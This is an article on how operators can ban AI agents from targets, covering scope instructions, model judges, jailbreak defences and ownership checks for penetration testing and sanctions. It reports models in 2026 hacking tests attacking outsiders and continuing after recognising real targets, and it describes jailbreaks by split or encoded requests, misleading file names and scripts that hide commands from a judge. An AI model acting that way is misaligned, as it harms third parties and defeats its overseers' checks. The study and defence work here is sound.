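In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Its later experiments suggest that such a statement helps but becomes less effective as the run continues. The researchers inserted a message into the Mythos 5 run telling the model to deal only with the hosts, services and accounts named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its response, but only 40% of the time when the message was three turns old. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours,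 so a rule in the opening prompt would have been much more than three turns old by the time it mattered.

Model judgement also matters. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models simulated hacking tasks based on 100 scenarios, each with a stated target. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
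| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Since the models faced the same scenarios, naming and scope can't account for these differences. But the low rates don't prove good judgement. The newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour, and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

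The evidence supports securing the network first, because that protects outsiders whatever the model concludes about a name. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run hacking exercises without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the task is solvable and to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, but the instruction still applies.

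### Choosing names that cannot collide

Irregular now recommends checking fictional names again before each run, since people keep registering new domains. This would catch a domain registered after the exercise was written. It might not have prevented the 2026 incident, because Irregular's account suggests that the domain already existed and the first check missed it, and repeating the same search could miss it again. A better check would look up the exact name in the public DNS under many common endings, which finds obscure domains as easily as famous ones, although it wouldn't find the site whose name was only similar.

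Testers can avoid the problem for hostnames by using names that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve the endings .test, .example and .invalid, along with the domains example.com, example.net and example.org. For a hacking exercise, an ending such as .test is safer than example.com, because example.com leads to a real web page. The tester's own DNS server can direct invoicing.test to a simulated machine. The public DNS has no address for that name, so the lookup fails if the agent gets out onto the internet.

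A model may recognise a reserved ending as a sign that it is being tested, and behave differently. The ending also protects only the hostname. An agent that fails to reach acme.test may look for "Acme" and find a real company with that name, so the name in front of the ending needs checking too. Reserved endings don't cover package names either, and would not have kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package on PyPI.

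## Banning by meaning

The rules described so far compare a string, an address or a file record with an entry on a list. A semantic rule, such as a ban on "any system that issues or stores invoices", depends on a judgement about meaning. It would cover a second invoicing server that the company sets up next month under a name the operator has never heard.

The check usually works like this:

1. The operator writes the description and, preferably, some exceptions, such as the manuals that explain invoicing.
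2. Before the agent acts, the surrounding software gives a model the description, the proposed action and some context, such as the ticket the agent is working on.
3. The model answers allow, refuse or unsure.
4. Ordinary code runs the action or blocks it. If the model is unsure, the code blocks the action or asks a person.

The threshold for blocking an action should depend on how harmful a leak is compared with an overblock. Suppose the model estimates a probability q that the action would hit the prohibited target, a leak does harm L, and an overblock does harm B. Blocking does less harm on average when qL > (1 − q)B, or q > B/(L + B). If a leak is 99 times as harmful as an overblock, the software should block anything with q above 1%. This only works if the model's estimates are accurate, which the operator has to test.

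### What a judge can work out from a name

A model that judges the running example would probably do better than the one-line ban on some names and no better on others, depending on whether the software also tells the model where each name leads.

| Name the agent uses | Model sees only the name | Model also sees where the name leads |
|---|---|---|
| billing.example.com | refuses | refuses |
| pay.example.com | may guess from "pay" | refuses, because the DNS answer contains billing.example.com |
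| 203.0.113.10 | cannot tell | unsure, because invoicing and the manuals share the address |
| the redirecting link | cannot tell, unless the link's text gives it away | refuses |
| "the invoice server" | refuses | refuses |
| docs.example.com | allows | allows, if it also knows that the address is shared |

The model recognizes "the invoice server" as a prohibited target, even though no list of hostnames contains that phrase. But even a very capable model can't tell from the address 203.0.113.10 alone that the machine issues invoices. The software has to look that up and give the model the result.

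The agent should not supply the lookup. A judge that accepted the PocketOS agent's guess about staging as fact would have repeated the agent's mistake. A description can also block harmless actions. For example, a model might refuse a page of the manuals called "How to issue an invoice" because the title resembles the ban.

### Meaning against spelling in sanctions screening

Banks face a similar problem when they check customers and payments against government lists of sanctioned organisations. Their software usually uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are, for example by counting the letters that differ. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve Board compared this method with language models.

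Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with four other strings: an identical one, an unrelated one, a variant that meant the same thing, and a similar one that meant something else. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." They had GPT-4o write the close variants, then reviewed them. Eight other models and several fuzzy-matching methods scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

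Across matching thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones. The four smaller models found as many true matches as the fuzzy method, with 80% fewer false ones. The larger models thus reduced both overblocks (false matches) and leaks (missed matches), whereas changing a fuzzy method's threshold reduces one but increases the other. The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so the choice of threshold made little difference.

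The models lost much of their advantage in finding true matches when Allen and Hatfield first reduced the strings to a canonical form, for example by replacing "ltd" with "limited". The models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method on the raw text, but only about 17% more after the clean-up. Their advantage in avoiding false matches hardly changed. Canonical forms can therefore recover many missed aliases with little effort, but they do less to separate two targets with similar names.

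The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than the fuzzy methods. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. The larger models would need 75 minutes to compare one payment with 10,000 listed names, one after another. Allen and Hatfield tried a cascade, in which code accepts exact matches and fuzzy scores above 98, rejects scores below 45, and sends only the rest to a model. This took 45% less time with no loss of accuracy, although they chose the two cut-offs using results from the same kind of data.

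The test covered spelling variants, which are the easiest aliases for a model to recognise. It left out individuals' names and languages written in other alphabets, and no pair involved a sanctioned company trading under an unrelated name. Comparing two names also can't show that one company owns another, which can matter legally.

### The agent's own reading and a separate judge

An instruction such as "stay away from invoicing" in an agent's prompt is already a semantic rule, and the agent judges its own compliance. This adds almost no overhead, and the agent has more information about its task than any outside check would. But Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue in *KAIJU* that a model can ignore such instructions because it hallucinates, an attacker has planted other instructions, or the conversation has grown too long. Nothing outside the model then stops the action. Understanding the rule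 is not enough either, since some models in the 2026 security tests continued after recognising that their target was real.

A separate judge is another model, or another copy of the same one, that checks each action but doesn't have to complete the task. In Claude Code's "auto mode", according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who had to approve most commands by hand eventually stopped paying close attention.

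Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate is only weak evidence of carelessness. Still, the realistic alternative to the judge is a person who approves nearly every request.

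According to Anthropic figures cited by Backslash Security, a software security company, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. If each legitimate action independently had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, an agent taking 200 of them would have a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

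### Letting a model classify and code decide

A model acting as judge can describe a request without deciding whether to permit it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind, called ResGate, in *Beyond Direct Access*. The model reports whether the request involves a valuable resource, which of six categories the resource belongs to, and what operation the requester wants to perform on it. Ordinary code then compares the category and operation with a fixed allowlist for that requester. The requester's identity comes from the login, not the request. The code refuses if the category is unknown, the model's answer is malformed or the model is uncertain.

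They tested it on 900 prompts in which an outsider tries to get an agent to use its owner's resources for the outsider's benefit, for example by training a model on the owner's graphics processors. All the tests ran in simulated environments that recorded the agent's actions.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| Safety policy added to the agent's instructions | 57.1% | 64.6% |
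| AgentDoG, an existing guardrail system | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| LlamaFirewall, an existing guardrail system | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 89.3% |

The written policy, which relied on the agent's own reading, prevented some attacks but also made the agent fail many legitimate tasks. LlamaFirewall had almost the same effect, so adding outside software doesn't guarantee a better result. Much of ResGate's advantage probably came from using the requester's identity.

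In the attack tests, ResGate's allowlist let strangers only check a resource's status. An attack should therefore have succeeded only if the model misread it as a status check or as a request that involved no valuable resource, which goes straight to the agent without being checked against the allowlist. The misreadings were concentrated in attacks on private code, documents and other knowledge, 58.7% of which still succeeded, compared with 6.0% of attacks that misused someone's identity or authority. This may be because a request for information doesn't always look like the use of a resource.

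ResGate also checks only the user's initial request. If a user asks the maintenance agent to "fix the broken links in the wiki", the request doesn't mention invoicing, so ResGate would have no reason to refuse it. The agent would find the link to the invoicing server only later, so a judge has to examine the agent's individual actions as well.

### A misleading file name

Someone who wants to mislead a judge may choose the names it reads. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise their tax documents. Someone else has put a file into a shared code project under a name that suggests a corrected tax return. The agent takes it for a misplaced tax document and asks to open it. The judge sees the same name, makes the same mistake and grants access.

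A list misses an alias because the name is unfamiliar, whereas here the judge misses the target because its name fits the user's task so well. An honest colleague could cause the same error by saving a copy of the invoice database as manuals-backup.db.

Pincer hides the words in a file's path from the judge by replacing each part of the path with a code, so /taxes/w2.txt might become /a33/77f. The same word always gets the same code, which lets the judge detect that two files are in one directory, or that the user's earlier tax work involved that directory. The judge can't detect that a file's name contains "tax". The codes depend on a secret key because the standard hashes of common words may have been in a model's training data, and the model may be able to reverse them.

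The judge then casts three votes, and the agent gets access only if all three are in favour:

- v₁ uses the user's own prompts and past permissions, along with the coded paths.
- v₂ also uses the file's contents, the agent's stated reason and its earlier requests.
- v₃ uses the same information as v₁, plus an access policy that the judge drafted when the task began.

The result is v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ v₃, where ∧ means "and", so nothing written in a file or in the agent's stated reason can reverse a refusal in v₁. Rathee and colleagues prove this, but the proof doesn't show that v₁ is correct, and someone who can choose where a file is stored may still influence v₁. The judge also drafts the policy for v₃ from the real names, so a misleading name can affect that vote. Rathee and colleagues accepted this because attacks succeeded 40% of the time when the judge drafted the policy from coded names, compared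 with 20% when it used the real ones.

The evaluation used invented work histories for a software developer and a lawyer. The table shows how often each kind of judge granted requests for forbidden files and for legitimate ones.

| Judge | Developer: forbidden | Developer: legitimate | Lawyer: forbidden | Lawyer: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with general safety instructions | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
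| Model with the user's history, unprotected | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| Policy fixed at the start of the task | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

Pincer leaked least, but it refused about one legitimate request in ten. Knowing the user's history didn't help the unprotected judge, probably because attackers could add false permissions to its notes. Rathee and colleagues highlight Pincer's results on files disguised as misplaced documents, but the dataset contained only 13 such cases. They also used a different model for each person, so the difference between the developer and the lawyer may come from the models.

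All this checking uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The simpler judges used roughly two to five times as many as an agent with no judge, and Pincer used two to three times as many as the simpler judges. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce token use considerably by letting the agent request several files at once.

### Rephrased and split-up requests

People who want a forbidden answer can reword a question until a filter misses it. The best measurements of defences against this come from chatbots, where the ban covers a subject, such as making chemical weapons, rather than a machine.

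Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers for Anthropic's models, one to check the user's request and the other to check the answer as the model writes it. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. A model generated thousands of examples from this list, and the researchers had them translated, paraphrased and disguised in known ways. The classifiers learned from many wordings of the same request, so nobody had to reduce each wording to a canonical form.

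Anthropic reports that in an automated test, 4.4% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded with the judges in place, compared with 86% without them. The judges raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so its result doesn't apply to that version. Anthropic says that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

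One apparent success during the prototype test had nothing to do with meaning. The judge had correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user before the software stopped the answer.

Further testing by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a private code that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Both attacks worked because each judge saw only half of the conversation. The researchers therefore replaced the two judges with one that reads the request and answer together.

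This used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full judge. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on internal signals that the protected model already produces. A "serious weakness" in the table is a method that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost, old system = 100 |
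|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judges for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One judge for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first stage, then full judge | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then probe and judge together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Overhead fell sharply, and Anthropic puts the final system's at about 1% for one of its models. The improvement in security is less certain, because with only one or two discoveries, chance could explain much of the difference. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. No one had found one for the final system when the study appeared.

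Attackers who use disguise also get less accurate answers. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two methods that split up the request and disguised the answer. The gap between the two methods suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

An operator who writes one sentence about invoices shouldn't expect error rates like these, because Anthropic trained its judges on many examples about a narrow subject, whereas most operators will give their description to a general model that hasn't been trained for the task. But an agent can also get past a judge by splitting up prohibited information, even without any bad intent. It might read customers' names in one step and the amounts they owe in another, then combine them into a copy of the invoices it was told not to open. A judge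 that checks each step separately wouldn't flag any of them.

A judge needs to see more of the session to catch split-up requests, but more of what it sees may then come from an attacker. Pincer therefore gives the wider context only to a vote that cannot grant access by itself.

### Whether a probabilistic judge is a boundary

Critics object that a judge of this kind gives no guarantee. Guerin and Guerin cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 model-level defences and broke them all, with success rates above 90%. An attacker who fails can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.956^50, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeating a request to billing.example.com won't get it past a proxy that bans that name.

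Guerin and Guerin propose leaving the planning to a model and the permission decisions to compiled code. In their system, KAIJU, a gate checks each action's scope, intent and impact, and whether an outside authority has cleared it. The model can't alter these limits or see the gate's decisions.

Judges also have trouble with code. Rathee and colleagues describe a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, by Ji and colleagues, in which the judge let most unsafe operations through. It blocked a destructive command that the agent issued directly but let the agent run a harmlessly named script containing the same command. A better understanding of the operator's words would not solve this problem, because the judge has to predict what a program will do.

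Defenders reply that a list is also unreliable, though its failures are more predictable. The one-line ban lets pay.example.com through every time, and no operator can write down every phrase that colleagues use for the invoicing server. A gate in compiled code has the same problem, because it must identify the target before it can apply a limit. Defenders can also point out that the practical alternative to the judge is often a tired user, and that the judge does no worse by Anthropic's measurements.

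The critics are right about deliberate attacks, because a judge that stops 95% of attempts is not enough to protect a payment system from someone who can keep trying. The defenders have the better case on ordinary mistakes, where nobody is searching for wording that gets past the judge, and even an imperfect judge catches many names that a list would miss. An operator can get both benefits by letting the judge block actions that the fixed rules allow, but never allow actions that they block. The judge's mistakes can then block more legitimate actions, but they can't override the fixed rules.

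### What a refusal covers

Suppose the proxy refuses pay.example.com while the maintenance agent is looking up an invoice total, and the agent also has the address 203.0.113.10 from a ticket. Trying the address would be ordinary troubleshooting if the refusal covered only the hostname, like switching to another download site when the first is down, but it would break the ban if the refusal covered the invoicing service. The agent can't tell from a bare "access denied" which of these the operator meant.

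When a model refuses a request, the refusal often seems to cover only that phrasing. For example, an agent might refuse to reveal a password to a stranger but then use it to log in for them. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of going after the same resource, with the same attacker goal and agent tools. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 7.6% of cases, depending on the model, when the attacker asked for the resource itself or the means to control it, and in 70.0% to 89.6% when the attacker asked the agent to use the resource on their behalf.

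Microsoft has proposed that in such cases a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts Humanist AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The rule is in a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company published for public consultation in September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

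In the example, the draft would forbid the agent to try 203.0.113.10 if it knew the address led to invoicing. The agent should then report that it could not get the total. But if the agent didn't know what was at the address, it could reach the invoices without realising that it was working around anything. The rule therefore helps only when the agent can recognise an alias, and something else has to resolve the names it can't recognise.

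The agent also has to know when a rule has blocked it. KAIJU withholds this so that the model can't learn the gate's limits by probing it. To the model, a blocked action looks the same as a failed one, and when an action fails, the system may try a different tool or different settings. That is safe only if the gate recognises the target however the agent reaches it. If the gate has missed an alias, these retries make the agent more likely to find it. An explicit refusal, as Barnes and colleagues recommend, lets a well-behaved agent stop, but it also gives an attacker more information.

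For most operators, whose agents are more often mistaken than hostile, the explicit refusal is probably better. It should state what it covers:

| Reason for the refusal | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The invoicing service is off limits | stop trying to reach it by any route, and report that the task is blocked |
| This tool may not open web pages | use a permitted tool for the same page |
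| The check could not identify the target | ask the operator before trying another name |
| The network connection failed | try again, or use another permitted route |

If the message gives no reason, the agent should assume that the refusal covers the target under all its names. This makes overblocks more harmful, because an agent wrongly refused docs.example.com will give up on the manuals instead of finding them at another address. The operator therefore needs to see these refusals and be able to correct them quickly.

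## Banning by ownership

An ownership-based rule such as "nothing that belongs to the finance department" covers billing.example.com, pay.example.com and any server that finance adds later. But a network request doesn't include the destination's owner, so the software has to identify the owner from other evidence.

Suppose the company in the running example, Acme, has moved its servers to a cloud provider, where the finance department and the documentation team have separate accounts. A front end at 203.0.113.10 receives requests for both and routes them by hostname.

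### Proof of control

The most direct method is to ask whoever claims a domain to change something that only its controller can change:

1. The checking service generates a long random code.
2. The claimant publishes the code, either in the domain's DNS records or in a file at an agreed place on its website.
3. The service looks for the code from its own network.
4. If it finds the code, it accepts that the claimant controls the DNS records or the website.

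A stranger can't easily fake this without breaking into Acme's systems or tampering with the lookup. But the code proves control at one moment, not legal ownership. A web designer working for Acme could pass the check, and so could an attacker who had taken over an abandoned subdomain.

A code in a domain's DNS records proves control of the domain but not of the server it points to. Anyone who registers a domain can point it at any address. A stranger could point a new domain at Acme's server, 203.0.113.10, prove control of the domain, and ask a security-testing agent to attack it. The agent would then attack Acme's server with only the stranger's permission. Fetching the code from the server itself prevents this, because the stranger can't put a file there. On a shared server, though, the file proves control of only one site.

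The service also has to decide how many names one proof covers. AWS's *DomainScope*, part of the documentation for its certificate service, describes separate settings for the exact domain, its subdomains and wildcards. If Acme proves control of example.com alone, the proof need not cover billing.example.com.

Proof of control can go out of date as soon as a domain changes hands or a contractor leaves, so the service should repeat the check before each job. Such proof also suits permissions better than bans. A company that wants a test of its own website will publish a code, but Acme has no reason to publish one for every agent whose operator wants to keep it off Acme's sites, and a missing code doesn't show who owns a site.

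### Registries, certificates and cloud accounts

Public registries provide evidence about owners who don't take part. Software can query them through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), the successor to WHOIS. For a domain, the response includes the company that sold the registration, some dates and sometimes the registrant's name, which registries often withhold for privacy. Registrants can also use a privacy service, register through a subsidiary or give false details, and they may not update the entry after a merger.

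RDAP also covers address ranges. The entry for 203.0.113.10 would probably list the cloud provider, since Acme only rents the address. Such an entry can stay correct for years even if the customers using the addresses change every hour.

Large networks also have autonomous system numbers, which identify them when they announce to other networks which addresses they can reach. If a university runs its own network, a ban on that network's number covers every address it announces, including new ones. But Acme's servers are part of the provider's network, so the provider's number doesn't distinguish them from other customers' servers. A network can also announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or as an attack. Signed records help other networks reject many of these announcements.

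A website's certificate links one or more hostnames to an encryption key. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the hostnames, often with a published code like the one above. Some certificates also name an organisation, which the authority has checked against company records, but many contain only hostnames. If one certificate lists both billing.example.com and pay.example.com, the same organisation probably runs both, although hosting companies sometimes put unrelated customers on one certificate. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers hostnames like these without listing them. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited new public certificates to 200 days, so the check behind one may be months old.

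Within a single cloud, the provider's records are better evidence than any of these. Every database and storage bucket belongs to an account, and the provider assigns the account's identifier, so a customer can't forge it. Amazon's access policies can require that a requested resource belong to a particular account. Amazon checks the resource itself, so the name the agent used doesn't matter.

However, an outsider can't tell from an account identifier who the customer is. Acme has to keep its own record of which department has which account, and the record goes out of date if someone moves the invoices to another team's account.

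In the running example, the evidence looks like this:

| Evidence | billing.example.com | docs.example.com | 203.0.113.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the DNS | Acme controls the name | Acme controls the name | none, because the code goes with a name |
| Domain registry | Acme, unless the registry withholds it | Acme, unless the registry withholds it | no entry |
| Address registry | the cloud provider | the cloud provider | the cloud provider |
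| Certificate | the hostname, perhaps with Acme's name | the hostname, perhaps with Acme's name | usually none |
| Cloud account | finance | documentation | whoever runs the front end |

pay.example.com gives the same results as billing.example.com. The old wiki link and the phrase "the invoice server" give no evidence until the agent's software has worked out where they lead.

Only the account distinguishes invoicing from the manuals, and a filter can use that distinction only if it can identify the account behind the front end. The public evidence is more useful for banning Acme as a whole. It covers every hostname under example.com, but an agent with the bare address could still get through, because the address's registry entry lists the provider rather than Acme. Banning everything the provider owns would block thousands of other customers, as with any shared address.

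### Owner, controller and authoriser

An agent also needs to know who may give permission, and the owner's name isn't always enough to determine that. For example, Acme might own an invoicing application it wrote, while an outside contractor has the administrator password and controls the application day to day. The machine it runs on might belong to a cloud provider.

When ordering a security test, Acme can authorise an attack on the application, but not on the machine or on other customers' data. The contractor could publish a code on the website but would still have no right to authorise anything.

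An action may affect several of these systems. The agent should go ahead only if, for each affected system, whoever may authorise the action on that system has agreed. Acme's consent is therefore necessary for an attack on its application, but not sufficient if the attack would also disturb the provider's machine.

Official testing guidance follows the same principle. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for agencies to set out which government systems outside researchers may test. It tells agencies to confirm that they are entitled to authorise testing of a system before including it. If the system runs on a vendor's service and the vendor won't give permission, the agency has to leave it out.

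*Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) from PCI SSC, which sets security standards for card payments, tells organisations to get a hosting company's approval before a test if their contract requires it. The scope can include systems that the organisation built or manages, but may have to exclude the host's infrastructure. It normally also excludes the web pages where customers manage their hosted servers, since testing those is the host's job.

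In a 2022 talk, PCI SSC advised testers to check who is responsible for each system. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* suggests asking the client whether it is responsible for fixing a weakness. This is a quick way to find systems that somebody else runs, but a client that is responsible for repairs may not be entitled to authorise an attack.

Cloud providers have given some permissions in advance. Since June 2017, Microsoft has let customers test their own resources in its Azure cloud without asking first, but they must follow rules of engagement that limit the actions as well as the targets. Customers may scan their own virtual machines, but may not overload a service or touch storage accounts outside their own subscription. They may try to break out of certain shared containers, provided they stop as soon as they succeed and report it.

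Microsoft also forbids testers to use other people's passwords, including ones that have leaked publicly. Its rules don't cover GitHub or LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns but which have their own reporting processes. Microsoft's ownership of GitHub therefore doesn't mean that the tests Microsoft permits are allowed there.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers run security tests on their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval, but only for listed services. AWS doesn't allow customers to run any security tests on Connect Customer, an unlisted service, even if they own all the data in it.

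Under a card industry rule that became mandatory on March 31, 2025, companies that host several customers on shared systems cannot forbid penetration testing, according to a copy of the standard published by WithPCI. To protect the other customers, a host can supply evidence of its own tests, with sensitive details removed.

### Ownership checks in penetration testing

In a penetration test, a client pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Companies now sell agents that do much of this work. An ordinary agent that visits the wrong website usually does little harm, but a testing agent may attack the site. Permission from the right party legally distinguishes a test from a break-in.

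*AI Pentesting*, which Shah wrote for Aikido, a company that sells an AI pentesting system, sets out minimum requirements for such platforms. The platform should verify ownership before testing begins and enforce the authorisation technically, because otherwise anyone could use it to attack strangers by ticking a box. Astra, another vendor, also requires verification before a scan and offers a manual method, as described in *How to verify ownership of an API Target*.

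Verifying the client's domain does not verify the systems connected to it. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* points out that a company may own an application without owning every cloud service, integration or shared host that an agent can reach from it. XBOW, which also sells testing agents, recommends listing these dependencies and confirming permission for each before the test. A human tester who finds an unexpected connection can stop and ask whether it is in scope, but an agent will do so only if its platform requires it to.

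Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* (2026) gives two examples of an agent drifting out of scope: following a redirect to another company's domain, and cataloguing the other sites on a shared host. Sprocket wants the platform to check every request before sending it, and to record newly discovered out-of-scope systems without testing them.

Combined with the guidance above, these recommendations give the following procedure:

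1. The client proves control of each domain and supplies written authorisation from someone entitled to give it.
2. The tester lists the hosts, login services and other outside suppliers that the agent could reach, and gets permission for them or excludes them.
3. The platform turns the result into an allowlist and tries it against systems that it should refuse.
4. During the test, a filter outside the model checks the destination of every request, including redirects.
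5. If the agent finds another hostname, it records the evidence of ownership and a person decides whether to add it.
6. The platform repeats the ownership check before the next test.

Suppose Acme authorises a test of billing.example.com, which sends users to a separate company's login service. The filter should stop the agent from attacking that service, even though the redirect came from an authorised page. But if the filter blocks all traffic to the login service, the agent can't sign in and will miss most of the application. The tester could sign in for the agent and give it the session, or allow a normal login and nothing else.

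Step 5 matters because the agent may work out who owns a target too late. In the 2026 security tests, one model had already broken into a company's cloud account when it noticed that the account had no connection to its exercise.

In a milder example from Shah, agents working on a staging site sometimes follow links to production, and the network filter stops them. Both environments may belong to the same client, so an ownership check alone would let these requests through. The allowlist therefore has to record what the owner authorised.

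The security group OWASP is turning such advice into a standard. Its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* requires a policy on redirects, regular revalidation of the scope, and protection against DNS rebinding. It only recommends awareness of other customers on a shared system. OWASP's overview, *APTS*, lists 173 requirements, 26 of them about scope. Nobody certifies compliance, and a vendor may assess itself.

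These are rules for good practice, not empirical findings. Sprocket acknowledges that nobody has yet independently validated its framework across several vendors. Vendors also benefit from safety requirements that their own products already meet.

### The 50 percent rule

Financial sanctions are the most developed prohibition based on ownership. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of "blocked persons", the people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze and may not deal in. A blocked person could escape a list of names by trading through a new company, which fuzzy matching would not connect with its owner.

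OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on any list. OFAC counts indirect ownership, meaning shares held through another company, only if blocked persons own at least half of that company too.

Let B be the set of blocked persons and companies, and s(j,i) the fraction of company i that j owns. Then i belongs to B if OFAC has listed it, or if

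Σ s(j,i) ≥ 0.5, adding up over every j in B.

The definition refers to itself, but software can apply it in rounds. It starts with the listed parties, adds every company in which they hold at least a 50% stake, and repeats the calculation with the longer list until a round adds no new companies.

In these examples, X and Y are listed persons and nobody else on the list owns any of the companies:

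| Who owns what | Calculation | Is the last company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y each own 25% of A | 25% + 25% = 50% | yes |
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | A is blocked, so its 50% of B counts in full | yes |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and A and B each own 50% of C | neither A nor B is blocked, so 0% of C counts | no |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of B | A is not blocked, so 0% of B counts | no |

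Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* explains that in August 2014 OFAC reversed the guidance it had issued for the sanctions over Ukraine and began adding different blocked persons' shares together. Companies in which two blocked persons each held 25 percent became blocked, even though their names and owners had not changed.

The chains are less intuitive. X has a 25 percent economic stake in the last company in both the second row (50% × 50%) and the third (25% × 50%, twice), but the rule covers only the one in the second row. In the fourth row, X's stake is 49 percent, and the rule doesn't cover the company.

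If each company in a chain owns exactly half of the next, every company in it is blocked, even though X's stake after ten links is only 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. This makes some sense if half ownership stands in for control, since whoever controls A can also direct its shares in B. But the rule counts only ownership and applies to each link separately, so multiplying the percentages along a chain gives the wrong answer.

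Ownership records are often incomplete, and software shouldn't assume that an unknown owner isn't blocked. If blocked persons own a known share k of a company, and the owners of a further share u are unidentified, the blocked share is between k and k + u. Suppose an agent that pays Acme's suppliers finds that k is 30 percent and u is 25 percent for one of them. The blocked share could be as high as 55 percent, which is over the rule's 50 percent threshold, so the agent should hold the payment and ask. If u were 15 percent, the blocked share could be at most 45 percent, and the rule would not block the company.

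### The Commerce Department's affiliates rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps separate lists that restrict exports. On September 30, 2025, it published a similar rule extending restrictions on certain listed organisations to unlisted affiliates in which they own at least 50 percent. BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended that suspension until January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless the government acts again. BIS has not yet responded to the public comments on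 the rule.

Treasury's rule continues to apply in the meantime. An agent that arranges both payments and shipments may have to treat an unlisted subsidiary differently depending on the date and on which agency listed its parent. The operator should store the rule's start and end dates with the ownership data, because the set of prohibited targets can change on those dates even if no company changes its name or owners.

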